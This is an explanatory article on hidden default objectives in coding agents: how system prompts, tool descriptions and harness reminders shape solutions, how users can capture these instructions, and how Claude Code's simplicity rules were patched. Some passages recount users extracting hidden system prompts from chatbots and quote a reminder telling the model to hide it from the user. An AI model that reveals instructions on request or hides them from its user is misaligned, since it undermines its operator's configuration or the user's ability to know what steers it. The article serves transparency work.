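# Hidden default objectives in coding agents and how to detect and override them

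## How an unstated instruction decides what counts as a good solution

A coding agent is a program that pairs a large language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) are widely used examples. A user asks for a change to a software project in ordinary language, and the agent makes it. Besides the user's request, the model receives text written by the agent's maker and by plugin authors, and colleagues may have left standing instructions in the project. Much of this text covers how to call tools and report back to the user, but some of it bears on what counts as a good solution.

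A default objective is the standard a coding agent uses to choose between solutions unless the user states another. It might favor the shortest code, the lowest running cost, or the fewest dependencies (outside packages that a project relies on). A default objective is hidden when the user has never seen it or does not know its effect. Because almost every request leaves something open, a hidden default can determine how software works without the user realizing there was a choice.

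### The agent loop and its instructions

Coding agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex. The agent assembles its texts into a request and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the agent runs the command, appends the output to the request and sends the longer request back. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call, and control then returns to the user. Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It builds the requests, runs the tools and manages the session. The loop can be short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a teaching agent called Ark whose loop takes 18 lines of Python, while its main instructions to the model take 33 lines.

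The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must resend everything each time. In Codex, each new request begins with the exact text of the previous one. An instruction near the top is therefore present whenever the model chooses which file to open, whether to write a test, and when to stop.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction stack" for the material that an agent adds to the user's prompt. Its best-known part is the system prompt, the top-level instruction text. Codex loads its system prompt from a file that OpenAI ships with the program, unless the user's configuration names another file. The stack also holds tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and argument format. Makers use the descriptions to direct the agent's behavior as well as to explain the tools. In 492 of the 493 Claude Code releases that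 Paixão and colleagues captured, the description of the shell command tool includes an instruction to credit Claude as co-author in commit messages.

Files and add-ons supply further text. A context file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds a project's standing instructions, and Claude Code loads the one at the project's root at the start of every session. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task. The model first receives only the skill's name and description, and the agent loads the rest when the task seems to need it. The agent can also delegate part of the work to a subagent, which is a separate model session with its own instructions. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed event, such as the start of a session, and its output can enter the model's context. Anthropic defines a plugin as an installable bundle of skills, hooks and subagents, so installing one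 can add text in several of these ways.

The last item on the list is settings, which include the choice of model and the reasoning effort, or how much reasoning the model does before it answers or acts. Settings can change the result even when the request stays the same. Where nobody has chosen a value, the maker's default applies. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) documents OpenDev, an open-source agent that takes its settings from the project's configuration, the user's own configuration and environment variables before it falls back on built-in values.

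### Objectives, constraints and trained preferences

A constraint rules out any solution that violates it. "Add no new packages" is a constraint, so it excludes a solution that adds one, however good that solution is otherwise. An objective ranks the solutions that remain. "Prefer few packages" is an objective, so a solution that adds more packages can still be the best choice if it is sufficiently better in other ways.

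A constraint holds more firmly when software enforces it than when the model has to follow it. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) advises against relying on a written instruction to prevent something that must never happen, because the model usually follows it but can still fail in a long session or an ambiguous situation. It recommends permissions instead, or a hook that inspects each command before it runs and blocks the forbidden ones. A "never" in a context file therefore behaves more like a very heavily weighted objective than a hard constraint. Users can also mistake an objective for a constraint, so someone who reads "keep dependencies to a minimum" as a ban will be surprised when the agent adds a package.

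A model acquires unwritten preferences in post-training, the stage in which its maker tunes its conduct, and they persist even when it is given no instructions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of task (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), left some of them out of each prompt and checked the output for all of them. In 41.1% of cases the model met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. Models did best on format (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only under some condition (22.9%). These habits also changed between versions of the same model. For example, one update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. The models are old and none of the tasks involved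 writing software, so the percentages do not carry over to today's coding agents. I expect the instability to matter more than the rates, because an unannounced update can change these preferences.

Someone can find and delete the text of a default objective, but a trained preference has no text to delete, so the user can only outweigh it with their own instruction. An agent can also have a written objective and a trained preference that favor the same thing, such as short code. The code then stays short even after the user removes the instruction to keep it short.

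### Why the default matters most when a request leaves room

A request is underspecified when it omits something essential, so that solutions that behave differently can all satisfy it. This is common even when people try to be precise. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites a finding from the work on SpecFix, a tool for repairing ambiguous task descriptions, that 43.58% of the descriptions in coding benchmarks had ambiguity worth acting on.

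A model can misread an ambiguous request in the same way on every attempt. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested for this by sampling programs repeatedly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 and grouping them by behaviour. Often all the programs for a task behaved identically and were wrong. In one task, the model had to return the maximum value from a list of integers, decimal numbers and strings. Claude consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the benchmark's expected answer was the largest integer. Such uniform errors affected about 3% of the tasks in the benchmark HumanEval, 11% in MBPP, 32% in LiveCodeBench, and over half in versions of MBPP that researchers had deliberately made vaguer. These were self-contained programming problems, unlike an agent's work on a whole project. Still, a user who repeats a request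 and gets the same kind of solution each time learns little about whether other solutions were available.

A simple score shows where a default objective enters. For a request r and a candidate solution s, let

score(s) = F(s, r) − w · L(s)

where F is how well the solution fits the request as written, L is the number of lines of code it adds, and w is the weight on brevity. Running cost or the number of dependencies can take the place of L, or join it with a weight of its own. Constraints act earlier, by removing candidates before any scoring. If one solution fits the request much better than the rest, F decides and a small w changes nothing. If several fit equally well, F cancels out, and any w above zero decides the matter alone.

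This model describes only the agent's behaviour. The underlying language model produces text piece by piece and need not compute such a score. No configuration file contains w, so an observer can only infer it from the agent's choices.

### A constructed example: rate limiting

Suppose a developer types "add rate limiting to my API, 100 requests a minute". An API here is a service that other programs call over the network, and a rate limit caps how often each client may call it. The developer does not mention that the service runs as four server processes that share the incoming traffic. The example and its line counts are invented.

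The agent could have each process count each client's requests in its own memory, refuse any past 100, and reset the count every minute. It could instead install a library, or keep the count in a database that all four processes share.

| Solution | What it adds | Most requests a client can get through in a minute | Test with one process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in each process's memory | 15 lines | 400 | passes |
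| Library with its default storage | 5 lines and a package | 400 | passes |
| Counter in a shared database | 40 lines and a database connection | 100 | passes |

The total can reach 400 because each process counts only the traffic that reaches it. If a client sends 400 requests and the four processes receive 100 each, no counter passes its limit. The same bound applies to express-rate-limit, a library for the Express web framework. Its maintainers say that the default in-memory storage allows up to the configured maximum multiplied by the number of instances. For the Python library Quart-Rate-Limiter, *Changing the store* gives the same warning and recommends a shared store.

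A preference for the least code selects the in-memory counter if the count includes the package's own code. If the count includes only the lines in the developer's project, the preference selects the library, which has the same fault when used with its default storage. Richter and Papadakis treat two programs as indistinguishable relative to a set of tests when both give the same result on every test. All three solutions give the same result on a test that starts one process, sends 101 requests and expects the last to be refused, so the default preference decides among them.

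Suppose the developer adds "across all four processes" to the request, and the fit of the in-memory counter falls from 1 to 0.5 while that of the shared counter stays at 1. The in-memory counter is 25 lines shorter, so it still scores higher only if w exceeds 0.02 per line (25w > 0.5). At that weight, 50 extra lines would cancel a perfect fit. An agent that used such a weight would be ignoring its user, and the fault would be easy to see. Under the original request, the shorter solution could score higher without such an extreme weight.

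The short solution may also be right. It is correct for a single process. Even with several processes, the express-rate-limit maintainers consider in-memory storage probably fine for preventing abuse, but they recommend an external store for enforcing an API's limits across servers. The developer never said which of these the limit was for.

### When the measure replaces the aim

Whoever wrote the instruction to keep code short presumably wanted code that is correct and easy to maintain. An agent can count lines while it works, but those qualities are much harder to check at that stage, so the line count serves as a proxy for them.

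Line count is a good guide to code quality over a wide range. Suppose the shared counter had started at 200 lines, with support for three databases and its own configuration format. Cutting it to 40 lines would improve the code by removing things nobody needed, but cutting it further to 15 would remove the shared count, and the limit would stop working. The score above adds the same w for each line removed in both cuts. A default objective becomes an optimisation target when the agent keeps improving the measure after doing so stops serving the aim. The tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

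Two things can stop a default from drifting away from its purpose. The first is a limit in the instruction itself. "Add no feature that the user did not request" gives no reason to cut a requested feature, whereas "make the code as short as possible" always favours further cuts. The second is the fit term. A test with four processes would have lowered the in-memory counter's score, and brevity would no longer have decided the choice. Defaults that favour more code can drift in the same way, since a count of tests or handled errors can also stop serving its purpose. How often agents actually go this far is an empirical question that this argument does not settle.

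### Why makers set defaults

If a coding agent's maker supplies no standard for filling the gaps in a request, the model's training determines how they are filled. Asking users to spell everything out is a poor alternative. Yang and colleagues found that models followed instructions less reliably as prompts carried more requirements, with performance falling by as much as 19%. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* identifies 47 programming problems on which less precise prompts consistently produced more correct code.

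Many defaults began as fixes for something the model did wrong. Valente's first instructions for Ark were 13 lines long. The model then occasionally produced changes to files it had never read, so he added a rule that it must read a file before editing it. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the instruction stacks of four open-source agents back to their developers' notes. Of the 444 sets of changes with a stated reason, 150 were made because of the model's behaviour, which was the most common reason. In one case, the developers of Gemini CLI changed its instructions to stop it from editing code when a user had only asked a question. Instructions that favour simple code were likewise a response to over-built code, a real fault that takes up reviewers' time.

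Makers also want to limit cost and delay. The agent sends the system prompt with every request, so a longer prompt adds to both, as do extra tool calls and long answers.

Removing all the defaults at once also has a drawback. Claude Code's built-in instructions cover how far a change should reach, when to write comments, what to do about security concerns and whether to run the tests before declaring the work finished. A user can replace them with a custom output style, a file that sets the agent's role and manner. Anthropic warns that, by default, a custom style drops all of these instructions, so a user who only wanted to remove a rule about comments could also lose the instruction about running tests.

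### Three senses of hidden

Sometimes the user cannot see these instructions. Agents generally do not display the full set, and Claude Code's source is closed, so Paixão and colleagues had to redirect its traffic to their own server to read what each release sent. The user's prompt made up less than a thousandth of each agent's latest request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that if Claude follows a rule the user did not write, the rule may come from context that Claude Code adds during the session.

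In other cases the user could read the instructions but hasn't. OpenAI publishes Codex's instructions in a public repository. Context files in shared projects are open to the whole team, but Anthropic describes them growing as every team adds its own instructions and nobody deletes any. Reading the instructions once is also not enough, because they change. Across the five agents that Paixão and colleagues studied, 29% of release-to-release updates changed an instruction or a tool. Claude Code's rule on comments changed five times. In 186 releases, it forbade comments unless the user asked for them; in later releases, it requires the agent to match the comment density of the existing code. A developer who compared code from the two periods might well attribute the difference to a new model.

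A developer can also know what an instruction says without knowing its effect. They may have installed an instruction in favour of short code, agree with it and never connect it with the client who got 400 requests through. Closer reading may not help, because the effect depends on the model and the rest of the stack. For instance, when instructions in several CLAUDE.md files conflict, Anthropic leaves Claude to reconcile them using its judgment. Paixão and colleagues had 1,886 captured requests but make no claim about how the instructions affect the resulting code. They write that finding this out takes controlled experiments that vary the stack while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

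## How to see the instructions an agent receives

To judge a coding agent's default objectives, a user has to read its instructions. They can read an open-source agent's code, read text extracted from a released package, consult a public version history, or capture the requests their own agent sends. A capture comes closest to what the model receives, but it contains only the text used in one session, so the other methods still help.

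| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The maker's text, including text for subagents and for later in a session | Which parts the agent sends under the user's settings, and values it fills in at run time |
| Text extracted from a package | Much the same, for a closed agent | The same, plus any text that the extraction overlooked |
| Public version history | What changed from one release to another | The user's own plugins, context files and settings |
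| Capture of one's own requests | The text that the agent sent | Text for situations that did not arise, and anything the provider adds on its servers |

### Source code and extracted text

Four of the five agents that Paixão and colleagues studied are open source: Codex, Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code, and Anomaly's OpenCode. Instructions are easiest to find in source code when developers keep them in separate files. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison points to Mistral's coding agent Vibe, which stores its main prompts as Markdown files. He also found two prompt files behind Codex's "/goal" command, which keeps the agent working until it judges a goal complete or runs out of budget. Codex adds their text at the end of a turn, so the first request of a session would not contain it.

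An agent's source code shows which instructions it might send to the model, but readers can easily misjudge which ones it does send. Paixão and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to match changes in the instructions to changes in the code. Developers can switch the model to a different prompt file by editing one line elsewhere in the program. The text can also come from another package, and a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) can control whether the agent sends it. The team eventually used a language-model agent to explore the code and find the edits that changed the instructions.

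Claude Code is closed source, but its package contains most of the same kind of text. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) is a public archive of this text, maintained by a company that sells a developer tool. A script extracts the text from each release's compiled code. In June 2026 the archive held over 500 pieces, including subagent prompts and the reminders that the harness inserts during a session. Piebald guarantees that the pieces are exactly what Claude Code uses. This is true of their wording, but Claude Code adds large parts only in certain environments or configurations, and it fills in some details, such as lists of available subagents, when it runs. The archive can also be incomplete without its readers knowing. A single update that month increased it from 350 pieces to 515, so failing to find a rule about dependencies, for example, in the earlier version would not have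 shown that Claude Code had none.

### Public version histories

The software developer Mario Zechner built a history of Claude Code after noticing that changes in its instructions altered how it used its tools. Zechner (2025) explains in *cchistory* that the program fills many gaps in the prompts at run time, so he had to run every old release instead of just extracting the text. Outdated releases shut down on starting, so his script first removes the function that checks the version. It then sends the prompt "hello" and saves the system prompt, the tool definitions and whatever the harness adds to the first user message. A website shows the differences between any two releases.

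Between Claude Code releases 1.0.0 and 1.0.67, Anthropic removed an instruction to explain non-trivial shell commands and another to clean up temporary files. Zechner suspects that the cleanup instruction had led Claude to delete files it should have kept. Anthropic also added a rule against emojis to the system prompt and similar rules to the descriptions of the file-editing and file-writing tools. Someone who tracked changes only in the system prompt would have missed the rules in the tool descriptions.

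*Claude Code Changelog* (marckrenn) describes a second community archive, which tracks feature flags along with the prompts. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps, and *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) turns them into a history that readers can search by date and model. These are not Claude Code's instructions. Published prompts can also be incomplete. In July 2025, xAI blamed its chatbot Grok's antisemitic posts on a line in the system prompt, but Willison noted that this line did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published.

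All these histories record someone else's setup. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025), a full capture from 9 December 2025, includes a section for people who run the agent in the VS Code editor, with its own rules for referring to files. That section probably won't appear in the requests of a user who works in a terminal, and no public archive contains the text that a user's own plugins inject.

### Capturing one's own requests

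Many agents let the user change the network address they send requests to. The user can enter the address of a gateway, a program that passes requests on to the provider and can save a copy of each one. A gateway can run on the user's own computer. Hodgson (2025), in *Same Model, Different Results*, used Claude Code's built-in gateway support to connect it to LiteLLM, and logged the traffic in a viewer called LangFuse, with both running on his own machine. *Claude Code Tracing* (2026) describes a similar capture through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, which takes less setup but sends the project's code through another company.

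Claude Code can also save its own requests. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a user who has turned on telemetry and log export can set `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` to `file:` followed by a folder name, and Claude Code will write each complete request to a file in that folder. Setting the variable to `1` puts the requests in the log instead, but by default cuts each one off at 60 KB. That limit would cut off the end of the first request that Paixão and colleagues captured from a recent release of Claude Code, which had 74,078 characters. Each log entry also includes the name of the part of the program that made the request, which helps to separate the main session from other work.

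Claude Code saves its conversations in the user's home folder, but Zechner found that these files leave out the system prompt and the tool definitions.

Capturing a whole session helps because the agent keeps adding instructions as it works. Hodgson found reminders that Claude Code attached to user messages and tool results without displaying them. One suggested that the model use its to-do list. Another came with every file the model read and told it to consider whether the file was malware and, if so, to refuse to improve it. Hodgson cites Anthropic's tests, in which this reminder and one other measure together raised the refusal rate for malicious requests from about 52% to about 96% in some scenarios. The figures don't separate the effects of the two measures and cover refusals rather than code quality, but they suggest that text added late in a session can matter as much as text at the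 top. A full recording can also include subagents' prompts, which are missing from the main session's first request.

Even a complete capture shows only what leaves the user's computer, and the provider can add text after that. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, first with no system prompt and then with one that only told it to speak French. The model gave the right date both times. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to print what appeared to be the hidden text. This text set the level of detail for answers at 3 on a scale of 1 to 10 and told the model to treat this as a default that users and developers could override. Willison could not confirm the wording, although similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before. A study of reasoning effort likewise found a hidden prompt in one of the routes through which a provider serves its model.

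### Why asking the agent is weak evidence

When the instructions are stored on the provider's servers, asking the model may be the only way to see them, and it sometimes works. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its system prompt in several ways, got the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably genuine.

But the model generates its answer, so it can shorten its instructions, reword them or make them up. It may also be instructed not to reveal them. For example, the to-do reminder that Hodgson captured ends with an instruction never to mention it to the user. The model also can't report text it hasn't received, such as a subagent's prompt or a reminder that the harness has yet to send. Claude Code is instructed to consult Anthropic's online documentation when a user asks about its features, so its answer may describe the documentation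 rather than the current request.

Answers to leading questions are especially unreliable. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's chatbot, asked for its system prompt and got a message saying Grok could not show it. The user then asked whether the prompt contained an instruction not to reveal it, and Grok said yes. Willison first reported this as a deliberate block. He later added that the cause might have been a display fault, since Grok's prompt seems to contain formatting tags that the website failed to show. If so, Grok's "yes" was just a plausible reply to the question.

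An agent's account of its instructions needs checking. If the agent quotes a rule, the user can search for it in a capture, but a denial is only weak evidence that the rule is absent.

### What 1,886 captured requests contain

Paixão and colleagues applied the capture method to nearly every stable release of five agents. They found 1,911 releases published before 25 August 2026 and ran each one once, in a fresh, isolated container with an empty working folder. They kept the default settings, except that they redirected the traffic and chose a model where the agent had no default. Every release got the same prompt, "I AM THE USER PROMPT", which also helped them identify the right request. A local server saved the first request that each agent sent to its main model. Some agents first ask a smaller model to write a title for the session, so the server supplied a fixed title and waited for the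 main request. All but 25 releases sent a main request.

The team then split the instruction text into 349,404 segments, each about a sentence long, and had a language model label each segment by function. On a sample that two of the authors had labelled by hand, the model's labels matched the final human labels 93.4% of the time.

| Agent | Tool definitions, share of latest request | Engineering guidance, share of latest instruction text | Latest request compared with the first |
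|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 77.4% | 1.1% | 2.3 times as long |
| Qwen Code | 72.3% | 9.0% | 4.5 times as long |
| OpenCode | 63.2% | 21.8% | almost a quarter shorter |
| Codex | 40.5% | 13.3% | 7.8 times as long |
| Gemini CLI | 18.9% | 19.7% | 1.4 times as long |

The system prompt takes up 9,517 characters, or 13%, of Claude Code's latest request, and the 20 tool definitions take up 57,346. The description of one tool, which coordinates several agents, is 19,290 characters long, longer than all of Claude Code's instruction text. Claude Code sends this description even to users who have shown no interest in the feature.

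The user's share was under 0.1% largely because the test prompt was only about 20 characters long. A more typical prompt of 500 characters would still make up only about 0.7% of the same Claude Code request.

Paixão and colleagues use the label "engineering guidance" for text on how to analyse, change and verify code, so it is a natural place to look for default objectives. In Claude Code, it now amounts to fewer than 200 characters, out of a total of under 17,000 characters of instruction text. Claude Code could still have more than a few default objectives, because a single sentence can state one and the team did not label the tool definitions. The team also warns that an instruction's share of the text does not show how important or effective it is.

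Each message in a captured request carries a role, such as "user" or "assistant", but the role doesn't always show who wrote the message. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text under the user's role. Both also sometimes insert a short message of thanks under the assistant's role, although the model didn't write it.

Reading one agent's instructions is little help in understanding another's. By August 2026, at least 95% of the segments in each of five agents' instructions appeared in none of the other four. OpenCode's instructions had overlapped more with other agents' in 2025, when 87% of its segments matched Claude Code's word for word in June and up to 90% matched Codex's later that year.

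### How the instructions change

Of the 1,867 updates that the team could compare, 544 (29%) changed an instruction or a tool definition. Most changes were small, with a median of 0.6% to 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent. A few were so large that 5 to 10 updates account for half the characters that each agent's developers edited. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool for looking them up on demand, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later.

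The length of a request is a poor sign of whether its content has changed. Across the five agents, developers added 306,176 characters of instruction text and removed 263,685, so the total grew by only 42,491.

Finding a change is easier than finding the reason for it. For the four open-source agents, Paixão and colleagues traced the changes to 496 pieces of development work, most of them pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before accepting). In 236 cases, or 48%, the developers explained why they had revised the instructions. In another 208 they explained only the accompanying program change, such as a new feature, and in the remaining 52 they gave no reason. The team could not include Claude Code because its development records are private. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026) describes how short fixes pile up in a prompt and how, without a record of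 their purpose, people have to guess which fault each one addressed. A user who wants to delete an instruction may therefore not know what problem it prevents.

An agent's defaults can change without the user noticing. Teams differ on how many comments they want in their code, and Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code's rule on comments had changed five times. Releases 0.2.49 to 1.0.128 banned unrequested comments. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the 1.x instructions with those of version 2.0, released in September 2025, and shows that the ban was gone. The announcement of version 2.0 focused on other things, such as a VS Code extension. *Claude Code System Prompt* shows that by 9 December a new rule allowed comments only where the logic was not self-evident. Release 2.1.154 added the rule about matching the existing comment density.

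The agent's instructions applied at least three different standards to the same request during this period, but it is less certain how much developers' code changed as a result. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* suggests that Anthropic removed the ban because the new model had already learned the behaviour in training. If so, comments would have stayed sparse after the ban was removed. The article doesn't test this, and the instructions alone can't show whether it is true.

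Piebald's public archive for Claude Code 2.1.186, released after the switch to matching the existing code, includes a communication-style instruction that limits comments to non-obvious constraints. Claude Code may send this instruction only in some configurations, so users have to capture a request to find out whether they get this rule, the one about density, or both.

The study's own captures are limited in the same way, because they contain only the first request of a non-interactive run. They leave out reminders, subagent prompts and the full text of any skill the agent loads later. For example, when Claude Code 2.1.69 moved its tool definitions out of the first request, the captures could not include what the model would have received when it looked one up. They also contain no project context file or user plugins, because the working folder was empty and the agents were freshly installed.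 The captures show what the makers supply at the start of a session, so they can serve as a baseline for a user's own capture but can't replace it.

### A routine for keeping track

1. **Capture a short session in a real project**, with the usual plugins, context files and settings. Have the agent edit a file and delegate a small task, so that reminders and subagent prompts appear. In Claude Code, a second capture with the `--safe-mode` option, which keeps plugins from loading their skills and hooks, shows by comparison what they add.
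2. **Save the requests** together with the agent's version, the model and the date. They contain the entire conversation, including any code the agent read, so they don't belong in a public repository.
3. **Compare after every update**, using the same task and settings. Paixão and colleagues first replaced values that change by themselves, such as the date, the temporary folder and the version number, and a user should do the same. If a difference is hard to explain, a public version history can show whether it came from the maker or from the user's own setup.
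4. **Search the tool descriptions as well as the system prompt.** A search of Claude Code's system prompt alone would skip 87% of the first request, including the co-author instruction in the shell tool's description.

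## How to recognise instructions that favour simple and short code

To find default objectives in a captured request, a user has to pick out the sentences that would make the agent prefer one working solution to another. Most of the text does not affect this choice. A rule about how to write file paths, for example, applies whatever the agent builds. Some of the relevant sentences contain an obvious word such as "simplest", but others look like advice on writing style.

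### Signs of an objective

Comparatives and superlatives such as "shorter" and "simplest", and related words such as "minimal" and "concise", are the easiest signs to find because a text search turns them up. The reader can then check whether the sentence sets a limit, as "Only validate at system boundaries" does and "Be extra concise" does not.

Some rules settle a trade-off without using words such as "simple" or "short". A rule against helper functions, for example, favours plain code over reusable code. One way to test whether a rule settles a trade-off is to imagine a task on which a competent developer would want the opposite. The rule against helper functions passes this test because it suits only some tasks. An instruction to avoid security vulnerabilities is simply a standard of good work, since it is hard to imagine a task on which a competent developer would want them.

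Another sign is that the same preference appears in several places, such as the system prompt, a tool description and a subagent's prompt, in slightly different words each time. This repetition shows a user how many places an override has to reach, but it is a poor guide to how strongly the preference affects the agent. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that earlier Claude models sometimes needed to see an instruction more than once, so some of the repetition may have been added only to make the model follow a rule as reliably as it followed others.

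The hardest sign to spot is a rule about messages that a model can also apply to its work. In the text that Piebald (2026) extracted from Claude Code 2.1.81, released on 20 March 2026, a section called "Output efficiency" includes the instruction "Try the simplest approach first without going in circles." Most of the section concerns the text that the user reads, but an "approach" is a way of doing the task. Claude Code's brevity rules exempted code and tool calls, but the exemption came directly after advice to prefer short sentences, so a model could take it to cover only that advice.

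### Three instructions from early 2026

*Doing Tasks*, a page on an unofficial site about Claude Code's source code, reproduces the part of the system prompt that governs engineering work. It lists eleven rules that every user's agent received, and five of them call for fewer files, features, error checks, helper functions and leftovers from old code.

These rules addressed a real problem, agents' tendency to write surplus code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compares agents' patches with reference fixes and sorts the surplus lines into categories such as overlong logic and comments that explain obvious code. Anthropic also saw over-building as a habit of the model. Its *Anti-Overengineering Prompt* for developers who use Opus 4.5 contains several of Claude Code's rules almost word for word.

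The instruction "Try the simplest approach first" was presumably meant to stop the model from building an elaborate solution before it had tried a plain one. Suppose a user asks for reminders at nine in the morning local time. The simplest approach is to add a fixed number of hours to universal time, which works in July but sends every reminder an hour off once the clocks change. The word "first" implies that the agent will move on if the simple version fails, but a test run in July would pass, so the agent would have no reason to try another approach.

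Another rule reads: "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." It is aimed at defensive code, which hides faults and makes the normal path harder to follow. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents' code degrades over repeated changes, includes a similar prompt, but it discourages only "abnormal" defensive checks. Claude Code's rule depends on the model correctly identifying what can't happen. For example, a nightly job might read a list of accounts and then update each one. Judging by the code the agent has read, every account on the list will exist when the job updates it. But another program could delete an account between the two steps, and the update would then fail. The rule does allow checks at system boundaries, but its examples are user input and external APIs, not a second program using the same database.

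The third instruction, "Three similar lines of code is better than a premature abstraction", was written to discourage helper functions that the program calls only once. It would mislead an agent working on an online shop that calculates sales tax in three places. When the tax rules change, someone has to update all three, and if they miss one, the shop charges customers the wrong amount. The word "premature" still allows the agent to write a shared function, but whether that function is premature depends on plans the user may never have mentioned.

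This rule also shows that simple code and short code are different objectives, because repeating a calculation can take more lines than sharing it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* lists duplicated logic among its signs of wordy code, so an agent that follows the rule could produce a fault that the study counts as over-building.

The limits on a preference for simple code matter as much as the preference itself. The main rules told the agent to leave no "half-finished implementations". *Doing Tasks* reports that the version for Anthropic's own staff also told the agent to run the test or script before reporting a task complete, and added: "Minimum complexity means no gold-plating, not skipping the finish line." Other users' agents did not get that sentence, though the staff version was also stricter about comments.

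### The Claude Code Prompt Patcher

Some users thought the simplicity rules went too far. On 2 April 2026 a developer published a script on GitHub that rewrites them in the user's installed copy of Claude Code. In *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, roman01la (2026) counted 15 to 20 instructions to be minimal and only 3 or 4 to be thorough.

The script rewrites eleven passages. It replaces the instruction to use the simplest approach with an instruction to use one that "correctly and completely solves the problem". It allows the agent to fix broken code next to its task, and to share logic when duplication creates a real maintenance risk. Subagents must work as a careful senior developer would. Some of the changes mostly shift emphasis. For example, the new rule on error handling begins with "Add" instead of "Don't add", but the model must still trust internal code, and the list of boundaries now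 includes files and networks.

To test the patches, roman01la asked both versions to port box2d, a physics engine for 2D games, from C to JavaScript and build a working demo. The original has about 30,000 lines in 56 files.

| | Unpatched | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,419 | 1,885 |
| Files | 7 | 2 |
| Search for possible collisions | compares every pair of objects | tree structure, as in box2d |
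| Smaller steps within each time step | none | 4 |
| Constants taken from box2d | 2 | 10 |

The collision search is the clearest difference. With n objects, checking every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 objects and 499,500 for 1,000. A tree lets the program skip most pairs that are far apart. Both versions could look equally good in a small demo, so a preference for simple code could determine the choice without anyone noticing. But the user had asked for a port, which should follow the original's design where that design matters.

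roman01la concludes that the unpatched agent stopped at "good enough" because its instructions told it to. The comparison can't establish that. It has one run for each version, and an agent can write quite different programs from the same prompt on two occasions. The person who judged the results had written the patches and knew which was which. No measurements of speed or physical accuracy accompany the results. On another standard the unpatched version might have won, since its author describes it as cleanly divided into modules, while the patched engine is a single file.

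The script applied all eleven patches together, so the test doesn't support the claim that three of them had the greatest effect. The script also replaced the old lines instead of deleting them, which gave the agent a new default objective, thoroughness. The extra 466 lines could come from the new objective as easily as from the loss of the old one.

The count of instructions depends on the unit, since the five rules for adding less in *Doing Tasks* contain 16 sentences. Some instructions belong on both sides, such as the one telling subagents neither to "gold-plate" a task nor to leave it "half-done". Others reach the model only in particular circumstances. For example, Piebald's archive contains a prompt for finding and applying simplifications in changed code, which is used only when someone types the `/simplify` command. Even a perfect count would not measure influence, because one sentence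 that applies to every edit can matter more than ten that rarely apply.

Not everyone wanted the rules removed. One developer who discussed the patch online remembered that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 used to add layer upon layer of abstraction. This developer was happy with a quick, hacky solution for a small change in one project but had to push Claude to do more in another, so a fixed default in either direction would have been wrong for one of the projects.

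According to comments under the script, by release 2.1.100, about a week later, Claude Code no longer contained three of the targeted passages, including the line about the simplest approach. In release 2.1.111 the script also failed to find the rules on extra features and similar lines, because Anthropic had merged them into one reworded rule that kept the same preference. A user who searches for a known sentence should therefore also search for its subject, such as "abstraction" or "error handling".

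The same comments describe a new section, "Text output (does not apply to tool calls)", which included a rule to write no code comments by default. Claude Code writes code through tool calls, so the heading excluded the code that the rule would have applied to.

### The same preferences in other agents

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found explicit rules about verbosity in the prompts of nine. Most of the rules it quotes concern the agent's messages to the user. OpenCode's default prompt asks for answers of fewer than four lines, Mistral Vibe's asks for under 150 words of prose for most tasks, and Aider's asks for a few short sentences before each edit. Claude Code also had numerical limits, including one of 25 words, but only in builds for Anthropic's staff. OpenHands' base prompt has no rule about length.

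Six of the harnesses also tell the model not to do more than the user asked, though their individual rules are narrower than that. OpenHands forbids several versions of one file under different names, and Hermes forbids refactoring or reformatting that the user didn't ask for. Mistral Vibe tells the model to leave unrelated code alone because code that looks redundant may be "load-bearing". An agent that follows Vibe's rule will keep lines that an agent aiming for the shortest program would delete. When a prompt uses the word "minimal", the reader therefore has to work out whether it means the smallest change or the smallest program.

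Barbaste and colleagues treat six harnesses as independently developed, and take the agreement between them as a sign that their developers all encountered the same fault. The fault is real, but the harnesses are not fully independent, and some of the agreement probably comes from copying. OpenCode's rule against creating unnecessary files is almost identical to Claude Code's, and Barbaste and colleagues note that OpenCode's default prompt also inherited wording about refusals from early Claude Code.

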